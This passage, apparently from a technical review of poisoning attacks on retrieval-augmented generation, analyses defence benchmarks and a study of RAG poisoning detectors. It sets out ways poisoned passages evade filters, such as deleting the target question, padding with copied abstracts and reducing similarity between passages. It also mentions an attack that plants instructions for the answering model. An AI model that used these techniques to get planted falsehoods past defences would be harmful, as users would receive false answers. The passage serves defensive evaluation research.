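The equivalent run on HotpotQA had a larger loss, 38 points, probably because its questions draw on several passages. If the first stage removes those passages, the model has to recall all the facts and connect them. An operator who chose TrustRAG for its ASR on NQ would have underestimated the loss on HotpotQA by more than half.

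### Single-passage attacks with five passages

CorruptRAG's designers needed only one poisoned passage per question, so the attack should be particularly hard for TrustRAG's first stage. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many they used per question in the benchmark, but their retrieval scores imply that it was five, even for CorruptRAG.

The relevant score is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, and recall is the share of inserted passages that the retriever fetches:

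F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an attacker inserts one passage and the retriever fetches it along with four clean ones, precision is 1/5 and recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or about 0.33, the highest value possible with a budget of one passage. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 1.00 for CorruptRAG, which requires all five retrieved passages to be poisoned and the attacker to have inserted no others, so the budget must have been five.

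Using the same budget for every attack stops one attack from looking better only because it inserted more text, but it also turns CorruptRAG into a different attack. The undefended system receives five poisoned passages and no clean ones, which makes the attack look stronger than it would with a single passage. Against TrustRAG, the attack looks weaker because the extra passages give the defence's first stage a group to find.

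The benchmark's results therefore can't show how TrustRAG would handle CorruptRAG used as its designers intended, and they would be a poor basis for choosing between TrustRAG and RobustRAG against a cautious attacker. A second set of runs with only one poisoned text per question would test both defences where their designs differ most.

### Adding correct passages to the corpus

The two expansions change the other side of the competition. They leave the defences out and make the right answer easier to find. These are the ASRs on NQ without a defence:

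| Attack | Standard corpus | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

CorruptRAG-AK is a version of CorruptRAG whose text presents the right answer as out of date, which gives the reader a reason to reject correct passages. This probably explains why it remains more effective than PoisonedRAG, whose passages support the wrong answer without addressing other evidence. A reader who also sees three correct passages has a good reason to reject a PoisonedRAG passage.

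Most of the fall probably comes from competition for the five places. Suppose the attacker inserts *b* passages, the corpus gains *m* correct ones, and all of them are equally similar to the question and more similar than anything else. If *b* + *m* is at least five, the expected number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved is

5 × *b* / (*b* + *m*)

With *b* = 5, the expected number is 5 when no passages are added, 2.5 when five are added and 1 when twenty are added. (These values of *m* are illustrations, not the sizes of the expansions.) An attacker facing twenty added correct passages can bring the expected number back to 2.5 by inserting twenty poisoned ones. Extra correct text therefore means the attacker has to insert more passages, but it doesn't rule out the attack, and a test that always uses five poisoned passages can't show this.

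Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, the attack succeeded on 48% of NQ questions even when only one of the five passages was poisoned, compared with 11% in the first expansion. Perhaps the retriever often fetched no poisoned passages, or GPT-4o-mini was more resistant than the model in the earlier experiment. The added clean passages also all answer the question directly, whereas the earlier experiment used whatever clean passages the corpus contained, some of which may not have answered it.

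Zhang and colleagues also began each added passage with the target question, which is how black-box PoisonedRAG makes its own passages easy to retrieve. Real text rarely opens with the exact question a user will later type, even when twenty encyclopedia articles mention the same well-known date. Ordinary repetition in a corpus would therefore probably give less protection than the added passages do.

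How often a fact is repeated across documents depends on the topic. Many web pages give the year a famous bridge opened, while the year a company changed its refund policy may appear in only one internal document. The expanded datasets are closer to the first case and the standard ones to the second, so two operators using the same defence against the same attack could need to look at different columns of the table.

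### What a defence gains in a more repetitive corpus

When the ASR is already low without a defence, it is hard to show that a defence works. In the second expansion, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on three of 100 questions. Even if a defence stopped all three attacks, McNemar's test would give p = 0.25, so this experiment could not show that the defence worked. In the first expansion, eleven attacks succeeded, and stopping all of them would give p = 0.001.

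The cost of the defence doesn't fall in the same way. Imagine a defence that stops every attack and turns each target answer into the right answer, but loses 17 percentage points of accuracy on questions that nobody has attacked. That is TrustRAG's loss on standard NQ. If *x* is the share of questions under attack and *a* is the undefended ASR, the defence improves overall accuracy when

*x* × *a* > (1 − *x*) × 0.17

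which means that *x* must be greater than 0.17 / (*a* + 0.17). These are the shares of questions that an attacker would have to target before the defence paid for itself:

| Attack | Standard corpus | First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 22% | 61% | 85% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 16% | 25% | 46% |

Even a 16% loss of accuracy is large for most systems. An operator who worries more about planted falsehoods than unanswered questions may still want the defence. But stopping every attack would not by itself justify that loss, and the case for the defence weakens as the corpus becomes more repetitive.

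The calculation assumes that the loss stays at 17 points, but it could well change, because a more repetitive corpus contains more groups of similar clean passages that a clustering filter might discard. In the last lighthouse case above, TrustRAG's first stage may discard the three correct passages because they resemble each other. The passages added in the expansions are more alike than most, since those for a given question share their opening words. RobustRAG gains from the same passages because each one is a vote for the right answer. TrustRAG may therefore be the better choice on the standard corpus and RobustRAG on an expanded one.

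Other parts of a system can shrink a defence's apparent benefit in the same way. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports that adding a reranker, which reorders the retrieved documents by relevance, can make earlier attacks much less effective. A defence tested without a reranker may get credit for blocking attacks that the reranker would have stopped anyway.

### Refusals that the attacker did not cause

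Phantom is a trigger-based denial-of-service attack, so the benchmark counts a refusal as a success. On standard NQ its ASR was 0% with no defence and 30% with paraphrasing. Taken literally, this means that the defence made the attack more effective.

A simpler explanation is that paraphrasing caused the refusals. A rewritten question can lose a detail or change a name, and the retriever may then fetch passages that don't contain the answer. The model then gives no answer, and the judge counts the refusal as a successful attack. The new wording might also have brought some Phantom passages into the top five, but this seems less likely because the retriever fetched none for the original questions. The user gets no answer in either case, but poisoning would be the cause only in the second.

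The same ambiguity affects results without a defence, because the ASR counts refusals whatever their cause. Phantom had an ASR of 35% when Zhang and colleagues replaced Contriever with another retriever, ANCE, and up to 73% in conversations of several turns. ANCE may have fetched poisoned passages that Contriever missed, but it may also have fetched worse clean passages, which would lead to more refusals even without an attack. In a conversation, the system can also lose track of what a follow-up question refers to, which could lead it to refuse.

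A control run would separate the two. The evaluator keeps the defence, the retriever and the questions the same, removes the poisoned passages and counts the refusals again. If *r*₁ is the refusal rate with poison and *r*₀ the rate without it, the attack accounts for about *r*₁ − *r*₀. If paraphrasing leads to refusals on 30% of questions in both runs, the attack accounts for none of them, and the 30% counts as lost accuracy.

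Zhang and colleagues drop questions that already produced the attacker's output, but this helps only partly. For Phantom, it removes questions that the undefended system refuses to answer, but not those that the system refuses only once a defence is in place. The selection probably also helps explain the 99% accuracy without a defence, so accuracy on unselected questions would start lower.

In targeted poisoning, refusals lower the ASR instead. A system that refused every question would have an ASR of 0% against PoisonedRAG and 100% against Phantom. A defence that makes the model more cautious will therefore tend to score well in one category and badly in the other.

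### The verdict on detection

Zhang and colleagues' negative verdict on detection is based on the perplexity filter and the norm filter. Both check for side effects of machine optimisation that are absent from PoisonedRAG's black-box passages. The results are good evidence that these two filters don't stop such attacks, but little evidence about detectors that combine several signals, as RAGuard does, or that read the answering model's internal activations.

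TrustRAG's first stage is also a detector, since it selects which passages to remove. It tends to remove clean passages too, which is a different failure from the perplexity filter's and needs a different fix.

The miss rates need careful reading even for the two simple filters, because Zhang and colleagues seem to average the miss rate over questions and count a question as zero if the retriever fetched no poison for it. In an invented example with 100 questions, the retriever fetches five poisoned passages for each of 80 questions and none for the other 20. A filter that never flags anything misses all 400 poisoned passages, so its miss rate should be 100%. The average over questions is 80%, because the 20 questions without poison count as perfect detection.

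The filter's accuracy can show that it flagged nothing. When the attacker inserts five passages and the retriever returns five, precision, recall and F1 all equal the poisoned share of the retrieved passages, which is 0.80 in the invented case. A filter that flags nothing is right about the clean passages and wrong about the poisoned ones, so its accuracy is 0.20, or 1 − F1. The benchmark contains results that fit this pattern, with a detection accuracy of 1 − F1 and a miss rate below 100%. A filter can therefore appear to catch some poison only because the attack was hard to retrieve. On Phantom's NQ questions, where the retriever fetched no poison, this way of calculating the miss rate would give any filter 0%.

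The FPR has the reverse problem. It is undefined when all five retrieved passages are poisoned, because there are no clean ones to flag by mistake. The attacks that get the most poisoned passages retrieved therefore provide the least information about false alarms. Running each filter on passages retrieved from an unpoisoned corpus would give an FPR that doesn't depend on the attack. The miss rate could then be calculated from the poisoned passages alone, pooled over all questions.

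## Deleting the target question from the poisoned passages

Evaluators who test a filter on PoisonedRAG's released passages can test it on different texts from one another. Running Zou and colleagues' code produces passages that begin with the target question, while loading the released archive directly gives passages without it.

In a preprint from October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym tested the effect of this difference by running the same filters on both versions, changing only whether the question was deleted. RAGuard's results changed the most. It missed 19% of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 76% when they didn't.

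### Two numbers that describe a poison set

Kumar and Sahaym use two numbers to describe a set of poisoned passages. An evaluator can compute both from the texts alone, before running any defence. Containment is the share of poisoned passages that contain their target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Length overlap is the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus.

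Take the lighthouse question again, "What year did the Harrow Bay lighthouse open?", and suppose that the 5th and 95th percentiles of the museum's clean passages are 40 and 200 words. Here are four invented poisoned passages:

| Opening of the passage | Words | Contains the question | Length between 40 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What year did the Harrow Bay lighthouse open? It opened in 1912…" | 44 | Yes | Yes |
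| "WHAT YEAR DID THE HARROW BAY LIGHTHOUSE OPEN: in 1912…" | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| "What year did the lighthouse at Harrow Bay open? In 1912…" | 52 | No | Yes |
| "The Harrow Bay lighthouse opened in 1912…" | 31 | No | No |

Containment is 2/4, or 0.50, and length overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. The third passage shows a weakness of containment. It has the same question in a slightly different word order, so a retriever would treat it much like the first two, but containment counts it as not containing the question.

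The experiments used four corpora. The general one is a 24,295-passage sample built around NQ, and its PoisonedRAG passages come from Zou and colleagues. For the other three, Kumar and Sahaym generated new passages from the published template.

| Corpus | Containment | Length overlap | Median length of poison | Clean 95th percentile ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (NQ) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37 words | 24.4 |
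| Medical (research abstracts) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 42 words | 2.6 |
| Financial (company reports) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 46 words | 5.6 |
| Legal (contracts in 150-word pieces) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85 words | 1.0 |
| General, question deleted | 0.00 | 1.00 | 28 words | 24.4 |

Containment is 1.00 on every corpus because repeating the question is the easiest way to get a passage retrieved. CorruptRAG also puts the question in the passage, as does HijackRAG, which inserts instructions to the answering model.

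Length overlap depends more on the clean corpus. A 42-word passage is shorter than nearly all the medical abstracts. The legal passages all have 150 words, so a poisoned passage of any other length is easy to identify. This is due more to how the contracts were split into passages than to the attack.

A length overlap of 1.00 doesn't rule out a length cue either. The poisoned NQ passages are well inside the clean range of 8 to 195 words, but nearly all have 33 to 43 words, while the median clean passage has 81. A score based only on shortness has an AUROC of 0.81 on NQ.

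### How RAGuard decides

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, designed RAGuard to retrieve 15 passages instead of five, so that more clean text is available. The filter then splits each passage into two halves and uses GPT-2 to compute, for each half *t* with *n* words,

*f*(*t*) = −(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

This is the average surprise of the words, or the logarithm of the perplexity. RAGuard removes a passage if any of three tests flags it:

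- *f*(first half) − *f*(second half) is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of values for clean text.
- The larger of the two values of *f* is in the highest 2.5%.
- The similarity between the passage and the question is in the highest 2.5%.

For example, if the two halves of a passage have values of 5.1 and 3.0, the difference is 2.1. If 95% of clean passages have a difference between −1.4 and 1.5, RAGuard removes the passage. The answering model receives the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

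The first test can wrongly flag 5% of clean passages and each of the others 2.5%, so the overall false positive rate should be at most about 10%. In Kumar and Sahaym's version, the rate averaged 9.8% over the four corpora.

Cheng and colleagues reported much better results than this version achieved. Under PoisonedRAG on NQ, their miss rate was 3.8% and their FPR was 2.8%, compared with 19.1% and 6.5% in the later experiment. The attack may explain part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on the white-box attack, whose optimised opening reads oddly next to the fluent text after it, and the first test measures this contrast. The later experiment used the black-box attack, which is fluent throughout.

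The published description also leaves some doubt about what they ran. In it, the thresholds come from 1,000 passages picked at random from the corpus. Most random passages have nothing to do with the question, while the retriever returns the 15 most similar out of 2.7 million. If the similarity threshold came from random passages, nearly every retrieved passage would exceed it, clean or not, and the FPR would be close to 100%. Kumar and Sahaym took their thresholds from clean passages that the retriever had returned for other questions, which makes the test workable but may not match the original.

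A second problem is that the results for parts of the filter are inconsistent. If a filter removes a passage when any test flags it, adding a third test cannot lower the false positive rate (FPR). Yet Cheng and colleagues report an FPR of 40.0% on NQ with the difference and similarity tests alone, and 2.8% with all three. The thresholds or the rule must have changed between the two runs. Kumar and Sahaym found no released code that would show which.

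### The effect of the deletion

The table shows results on the NQ passages for filters that judge each passage alone. The last two rows are reference detectors, not real defences. Kumar and Sahaym built one to check only whether the passage contains the question, and the other to check only how short the passage is.

| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | FPR with | FPR without |
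|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 93.0% | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| Containment only | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Length only | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, which means it ordered the passages less accurately. Its FPR hardly changed, so the extra misses didn't come from a more lenient threshold. Choosing a different threshold would not have helped much, since the miss rate still rose from 21.6% to 79.6% at an FPR of exactly 5%.

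The question probably affects more than one of RAGuard's tests. It makes the passage more similar to what the user asked, and it takes up about nine of the 37 words, or about half of the passage's first half, so deleting it also changes the comparison between halves. This matters because Cheng and colleagues' security guarantee multiplies the miss rates of the three tests as if they failed independently. If two tests each miss 30% of the poisoned passages, 9% get past both when the failures are independent, but 30% do when both tests miss the same passages.

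Before the deletion, RAGuard did no better than the containment check. These are the miss rates with every detector set to an FPR of 5%:

| Corpus | RAGuard | Containment only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 21.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Medical | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Financial | 30.9% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Legal | 8.7% | 3.9% | 18.3% |

On the medical corpus, a word count gets the same perfect result as RAGuard. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that if every poisoned passage contains the question, or if the poisoned passages have unusual lengths, near-perfect detection is no evidence that a filter uses anything beyond these cues. RAGuard could still be using other information, but a test that a word count can pass can't show that it is.

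An operator could still run a containment check, since it takes almost no computation and catches anyone who uses PoisonedRAG's code unchanged. The check would not work for long against attackers who read the literature. Kumar and Sahaym cite three attacks from 2026, CamoDocs, RefineRAG and InceptionRAG, whose designers leave out the question because filters can detect it.

### What the deletion costs the attacker

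PoisonedRAG includes the target question in its poisoned passages to help them get retrieved, so deleting the question could make a passage harder to retrieve. Evading the filter does not help an attacker if the retriever no longer returns the passage. Kumar and Sahaym therefore report retrieval survival, the share of edited poisoned passages that the retriever still returns for their target question.

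With ten candidates per question, the retriever returned 99% of the original passages and 93% of the shortened ones. Multiplying by RAGuard's miss rates gives the share of inserted passages that get through both steps:

with the question: 0.99 × 0.191 ≈ 0.19

without it: 0.93 × 0.763 ≈ 0.71

The attacker loses a few passages in retrieval and gains far more at the filter.

This result depends on the size of the corpus and the number of passages retrieved. Kumar and Sahaym also used Contriever to rank the poisoned passages against the clean passages in Zou and colleagues' release, and kept the top five. On average, 4.79 of the five were poisoned when the poisoned passages contained the target question, and 2.40 when they didn't. The number of questions for which all five were poisoned fell from 86 to 14.

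The deletion is therefore expensive for the attacker under the original test's conditions, but it doesn't end the attack. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages at two out of five, the attack still succeeded on 76% of NQ questions. (Those passages contained the question, so the rate without it could be somewhat different.)

Real attackers may also not know the exact wording of the question. In the experiments, the simulated user types the target question exactly, but a visitor to the museum might ask "when was harrow bay lighthouse built". A passage that opens with the attacker's guess at the wording would then have a containment of zero for the question actually asked. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies retrieval separately and varies how much of the query the attacker knows. It accounts for query length,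 because four known words make up a larger share of a short query than of a long one. A test in which the attacker knows only part of the question would be more realistic than one that uses either version of the PoisonedRAG passages.

### Filters that compare the passages

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which looks for poisoned passages that resemble each other. It estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then picks out that many.

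RAGDefender first estimates the number of poisoned passages, *N*. For questions that need only one passage, it divides the retrieved passages into two clusters. It also finds the five most important words in the retrieved set by TF-IDF, a standard weighting, and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If at most half of the passages do, *N* is the size of the smaller cluster. Otherwise it is the size of the larger one. For questions that need several passages, *N* is the number of passages whose average and median similarity to the others are both above the level for the whole set.

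RAGDefender then lists the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if *N* is 1. It scores each passage by how often the passage appears in these pairs and how similar the pairs are, then removes the *N* highest-scoring passages.

Suppose the retriever returns five near-identical poisoned passages giving 1912 and five varied clean passages. If the clusters separate them correctly, *N* is 5 and there are ten pairs to list. The five poisoned passages form ten pairs, so each appears four times, no clean passage appears, and RAGDefender removes the right five. But if one clean passage lands in the poisoned cluster, the clusters contain six and four passages. Because the important words appear in only half of the passages, *N* is 4, and one poisoned passage stays.

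In the method for single-passage questions, neither cluster can be empty, so RAGDefender always removes at least one passage, even if none are poisoned, and always keeps at least one, even if all are. If only one passage is poisoned, RAGDefender would probably remove a clean passage rather than the poisoned one.

Kim and colleagues mostly tested conditions that avoid these cases. They assumed that the retriever returns at least one clean passage, and they used between one and six poisoned passages for each clean one. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on NQ, with four poisoned passages per clean one and GPT-4o as the answering model, they measured an ASR of 3% for RAGDefender and 84% for RobustRAG. This comparison disadvantages RobustRAG, because four in five of the votes come from poisoned passages.

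RAGDefender also runs without a language model and takes under a second per question on an ordinary processor, which is an advantage over defences that query the answering model once for every passage.

### The released filters on the released passages

Most of the filters in the deletion experiment were new implementations, but Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of RAGDefender and TrustRAG's first stage on the released NQ passages. They tested two sets of passages for each question. One had five clean and five poisoned passages, and the other had the five of those ten that Contriever ranked highest.

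| Filter | Passages screened | Poison removed, with the question | Poison removed, without it | Poison left per question, with | Poison left per question, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 10 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Top 5 | 99.0% | 85.0% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender | 10 | 88.4% | 83.0% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| RAGDefender | Top 5 | 71.4% | 59.6% | 1.37 | 0.97 |

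With ten passages, deleting the target question made little difference. Both filters rely on the five poisoned passages being similar to each other, and they remain similar after the deletion. Testing the filters properly would require fewer or more varied poisoned passages.

Kim and colleagues tried the second of these by making the poisoned passages for MS MARCO less similar to each other. The ASR with RAGDefender was 15%, compared with 4% to 10% for ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, depending on the answering model. The filter still stopped most attacks, but the higher ASR suggests that it relies in good part on the similarity between poisoned passages to detect them.

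The results for the top five passages are harder to interpret because deleting the question also changes which passages the retriever selects. When the poisoned passages contained the question, TrustRAG's 99% removal rate came mostly from removing every passage from the prompt, which it did for 84 of the 100 questions. Deleting the question let more clean passages reach the filter, which then had to distinguish them from the poisoned ones. The removal rate fell to 85%, which is probably a better estimate of how well TrustRAG makes that distinction.

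RAGDefender always leaves at least one passage in the prompt. All five passages were poisoned on 86 questions, so it could remove at most about 82% of the retrieved poison overall. Its removal rate was also lower when the target question was deleted from the poisoned passages, but fewer of them remained per question (0.97 compared with 1.37) because the retriever had returned half as many. The model therefore received less poison, although the removal rate alone would suggest that the deletion had helped the attacker.

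Deleting the question had a larger effect on simpler comparisons between passages. The near-duplicate filter missed 68% of the poisoned passages when they included the question and 99% when they did not. Before the deletion, all five passages for a target opened with the same question, and that shared text evidently made many of them similar enough to count as duplicates.

The share of clean passages these filters remove also depends heavily on the set-up. TrustRAG's released first stage removed 12% of the clean passages in the sets of ten. Cheng and colleagues measured 55% for TrustRAG on NQ under the same attack. On the financial corpus, Kumar and Sahaym's own implementation removed 67%, perhaps because passages from company reports often resemble each other.

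### How 21 evaluations built their poison

The deletion experiment matters more if many evaluations use poisoned passages that contain the target question. Kumar and Sahaym checked 21 published evaluations for this by reading the papers and released code and, where possible, measuring the released passages.

| Poisoned passages | Evaluations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the target question | 8 | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, TRIS, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark |
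| Have a length or repetition cue instead | 5 | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG |
| Have neither the question nor those cues | 2 | GMTP, which tests on machine-optimised text |
| Can't be determined from what was published | 6 | RAGuard, RevPRAG, DRS |

The number with the question in the passages is between 8 and 14, depending on the undetermined cases. RAGuard is one of the undetermined cases, so it isn't clear how much of its published performance came from having the question in the passages.

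Four of the five evaluations in the second row repeat the poisoned text two to ten times within a passage. In the fifth, which tests a detector named D-SCAN, a passage's length is a strong clue to whether it is poisoned. Removing the question would have no effect in these evaluations, but a filter could score well by detecting repetition or unusual length.

General descriptions of the poison often don't make clear whether the passages include the target question. *GuardRAG*, for example, says that it uses "released attack artifacts or public generation protocols". For PoisonedRAG, the released artifacts could be passages without the question, while the public protocol could produce passages with it.

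The evaluations of TrustRAG, TRIS and TriShieldRAG (another layered defence) were the three of the 21 that had already tried removing the question. All three reported only the ASR at one fixed threshold, with no FPR for the comparison. The TRIS and TriShieldRAG evaluations found that a filter stopped working when the question was removed, but the TrustRAG evaluation did not. TrustRAG's paper describes passages without the question as its default, but Kumar and Sahaym found that its released attack code has no option to produce them.

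### Why one control can mislead

Suppose every poisoned passage contains the question and is much shorter than any clean passage. A filter that can use either cue will still catch every poisoned passage after an evaluator deletes the question, because the length is enough. The evaluator might wrongly conclude that the filter responds to the false claim itself. Another evaluator who changed only the length would make the same mistake.

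Kumar and Sahaym observed half of this pattern in their own detector, a small neural network whose inputs include both cues. They tested two changes separately: deleting the question and padding short poisoned passages to an ordinary length. The table shows how much each change raised the network's miss rate.

| Corpus | Question deleted | Length matched |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 percentage point | 98 percentage points |
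| Financial | 42 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The network would seem robust on the medical corpus if an evaluator only deleted the question, and on the financial corpus if they only changed the length. This difference fits the passage lengths in each corpus. Poisoned medical passages were far shorter than clean ones, so length was a sufficient cue. In the financial corpus the lengths overlapped, and the network depended more on the question.

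The same reasoning applies to the opposite conclusions about TrustRAG and TriShieldRAG, since each evaluation used only one control. It also means that a control with no effect is worth publishing, because the result helps researchers decide what to examine next.

### How far the results reach

The change in RAGuard's miss rate is too large to be due to chance. Each combination of corpus, attack and poison version had 40 evaluation questions. Even if the five passages for each question were always all caught or all missed, leaving only 40 independent observations, the 95% Wilson intervals for the two miss rates would be about 10% to 34% and 61% to 87%. The smaller changes are less certain. For example, TrustRAG's miss rate in Kumar and Sahaym's own implementation rose from 0% to 7%, which could come from a few questions.

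It is less clear how well the result describes RAGuard as its designers built it, because Kumar and Sahaym reimplemented RAGuard and six other defences, and set RAGuard's thresholds from at most 200 clean passages. In an earlier draft, they fitted DRS to too few clean passages, and it removed 98.5% of the clean NQ passages, compared with 15.4% when they used the number its designers specify. They found and disclosed this error, but a similar one in RAGuard would be hard to spot without the original code.

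The main experiments used one retriever, no reranker and corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 passages, while the full NQ corpus has 2.7 million. The retrieval survival rate would probably be lower in a corpus of that size, as the test with the top five Contriever passages suggests. A different retriever could also change how much the question contributes to similarity, and so affect both the survival rate and RAGuard's third test.

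The two profile numbers have weaker support than the deletion result. Kumar and Sahaym use them to predict which corpora will produce near-perfect detection, and the predictions fit all four corpora, but four cases can't establish a general rule. For individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence, predictions based on the profile got the direction of the change in miss rate wrong at 40 of 90 points. If each change could only be up or down, random guessing would be wrong at about 45. An evaluator can use containment and length overlap as a warning that a test is too easy, but not to predict how well a particular filter will work once the cues are gone.

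## Padding short poison: when the ranking holds and the threshold fails

Kumar and Sahaym's small neural network let through nearly all of the medical poison that they had padded to an ordinary length. The network's AUROC was still 0.953, which would look like a good result in most papers.

### The padding experiment

The network estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned. Its inputs include the passage's length, embedding and wording, whether the passage contains the question, and how it compares with the other retrieved passages. Kumar and Sahaym use the network because they can remove its inputs one group at a time, which is rarely possible with someone else's filter. They don't propose it as a defence.

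For the padding, they took sentences from clean abstracts and shuffled the words. The poisoned claim itself stayed intact. These are the detector's results on the medical corpus:

| Measure | Before padding | After padding with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Miss rate at the detector's own threshold | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| FPR at the detector's own threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% |
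| Miss rate at an FPR of 5% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Inserted poison that reached the prompt | 0% | 94% |

An invented example shows how the AUROC can stay so high. Suppose the detector flags every passage with a score above 0.5, and that before padding it gives four poisoned passages scores of about 0.98 and six clean ones scores of about 0.01. After padding, the poisoned passages get 0.20, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.02, while the clean ones get 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.00. The poisoned passage has the higher score in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage, so the AUROC is 0.96. But the highest score is only 0.20, so the detector misses all four poisoned passages. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught three of them with no false alarms.

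The FPR did not indicate the failure either, because it was zero before and after padding. An operator who monitored only complaints about missing clean passages would have noticed no change.

The 32.1% in the table is the miss rate from a matched-FPR comparison. The evaluator replaces the detector's own threshold with one that flags 5% of the clean passages in the test, which shows how few poisoned passages the detector could miss with a well-chosen threshold and the same ranking. An operator can't set the threshold this way, because it requires knowing which test passages are clean. The figure is also imprecise because the medical test had only roughly 200 clean candidates. Flagging 5% of them means flagging about ten passages, and the same threshold could have an FPR of anywhere from 3% to 9% on new clean passages.

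### Why the detector's threshold was in the wrong place

Kumar and Sahaym derived the detector's threshold from costs. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is poisoned, and suppose that letting a poisoned passage through costs ρ times as much as blocking a clean one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* × ρ ≥ (1 − *p*) × 1, which means *p* ≥ 1/(1 + ρ)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05.

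This rule is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores are real probabilities and about 30% of the passages that score 0.3 are poisoned. Expected calibration error groups passages into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the true share of poison in each bin. After padding with shuffled words, the error was 0.471. Nearly half of the candidates were poisoned, so an error that large means the detector scored almost everything close to zero.

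In training, the network had learned to associate short passages with poison, so padding made poisoned passages look clean. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the network without the length input, its miss rate on passages padded with shuffled words fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. (These figures come from a separate run with three random seeds, so they differ slightly from those above.) Relying on a feature that only happens to correlate with the correct label is one of the ten pitfalls that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes as widespread in security research.

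The improved network still did not recognise false claims. The padded passages still contained the target question, which the network could use as a cue. With the question deleted as well, every version of the network missed at least 99% of the poison.

Kumar and Sahaym also trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on the same inputs as the network. The trees caught every padded passage, with an AUROC of 1.000. One plausible reason is that a tree can separate the training data with a single split on whether the passage contains the question, so it doesn't need length. Other detectors with the same inputs therefore won't necessarily fail after padding as the network did. Deleting the question and matching the length defeated the trees too, leaving them with an AUROC of 0.571 and a miss rate of 100%.

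### Shuffled words as a placebo

Padding a passage with real medical prose changes its content as well as its length, and a filter may let the passage through because most of it is now real medical prose. Kumar and Sahaym therefore used three fillers of the same length: clean sentences, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and made-up words. The shuffled filler has the length and vocabulary of the clean sentences but no coherent content, so a failure that occurs with both can't be due to coherent content.

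| Defence | Miss rate before padding | Clean prose | Shuffled words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RAGuard | 0.0% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| DRS | 70.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's network | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 96.8% |

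With clean prose alone, all six seem to depend on length. An earlier draft of the paper led with the claim that the perplexity filter fails, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew it after running the placebo.

The perplexity result reversed because the filter averages the surprise of all the words in a passage. Take an invented poisoned passage of 42 words with an average surprise of 5.5, and a filter that flags anything above 5.0. Padding it to 200 words with clean prose, at an average of 3.5 per word, gives

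(42 × 5.5 + 158 × 3.5) / 200 ≈ 3.9

and the passage gets through. Shuffled text is much harder to predict. At an average of 7.5, the same sum gives about 7.1, far above the threshold. The filler sets the score in both cases, and length matters only because it determines how much filler there is. RAGuard uses the same measure on each half of the passage, so it has the same weakness.

The withdrawal affects only the explanation for these misses. An attacker has no reason to pad with gibberish when real abstracts are free to copy, and padding with real abstracts got about a third of the poison past the perplexity filter and half of it past RAGuard. Retrieval fell only modestly, and the retriever still returned 84% of those passages. The clean-prose column is relevant to operators who want to know whether padding works as an attack, while the shuffled column is for researchers studying what a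 filter responds to.

TrustRAG's first stage failed with all three fillers, and its miss rate rose from zero to 82.7% with shuffled words. This stage measures how similar the passages are, and padding the five passages with different filler makes them less similar. Shuffling the filler doesn't remove that effect, so the placebo is less conclusive for TrustRAG than for the perplexity filter. A better control would add the same padding to all five passages for a question, which would change their length but keep them similar.

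RAGDefender's 15.1% is less impressive than it looks because its false positive rate (FPR) rose from 5.5% to 36.4%. It caught most of the poison but also discarded more than a third of the clean passages.

Padding also requires a corpus whose passages vary in length. It was meant to remove the length cue, but on the legal corpus, where every clean passage has 150 words, it made the poison longer than the clean passages. A check for short passages then had an AUROC of 0.024, which means it almost always ranked clean passages as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

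### A bad threshold or a lost signal

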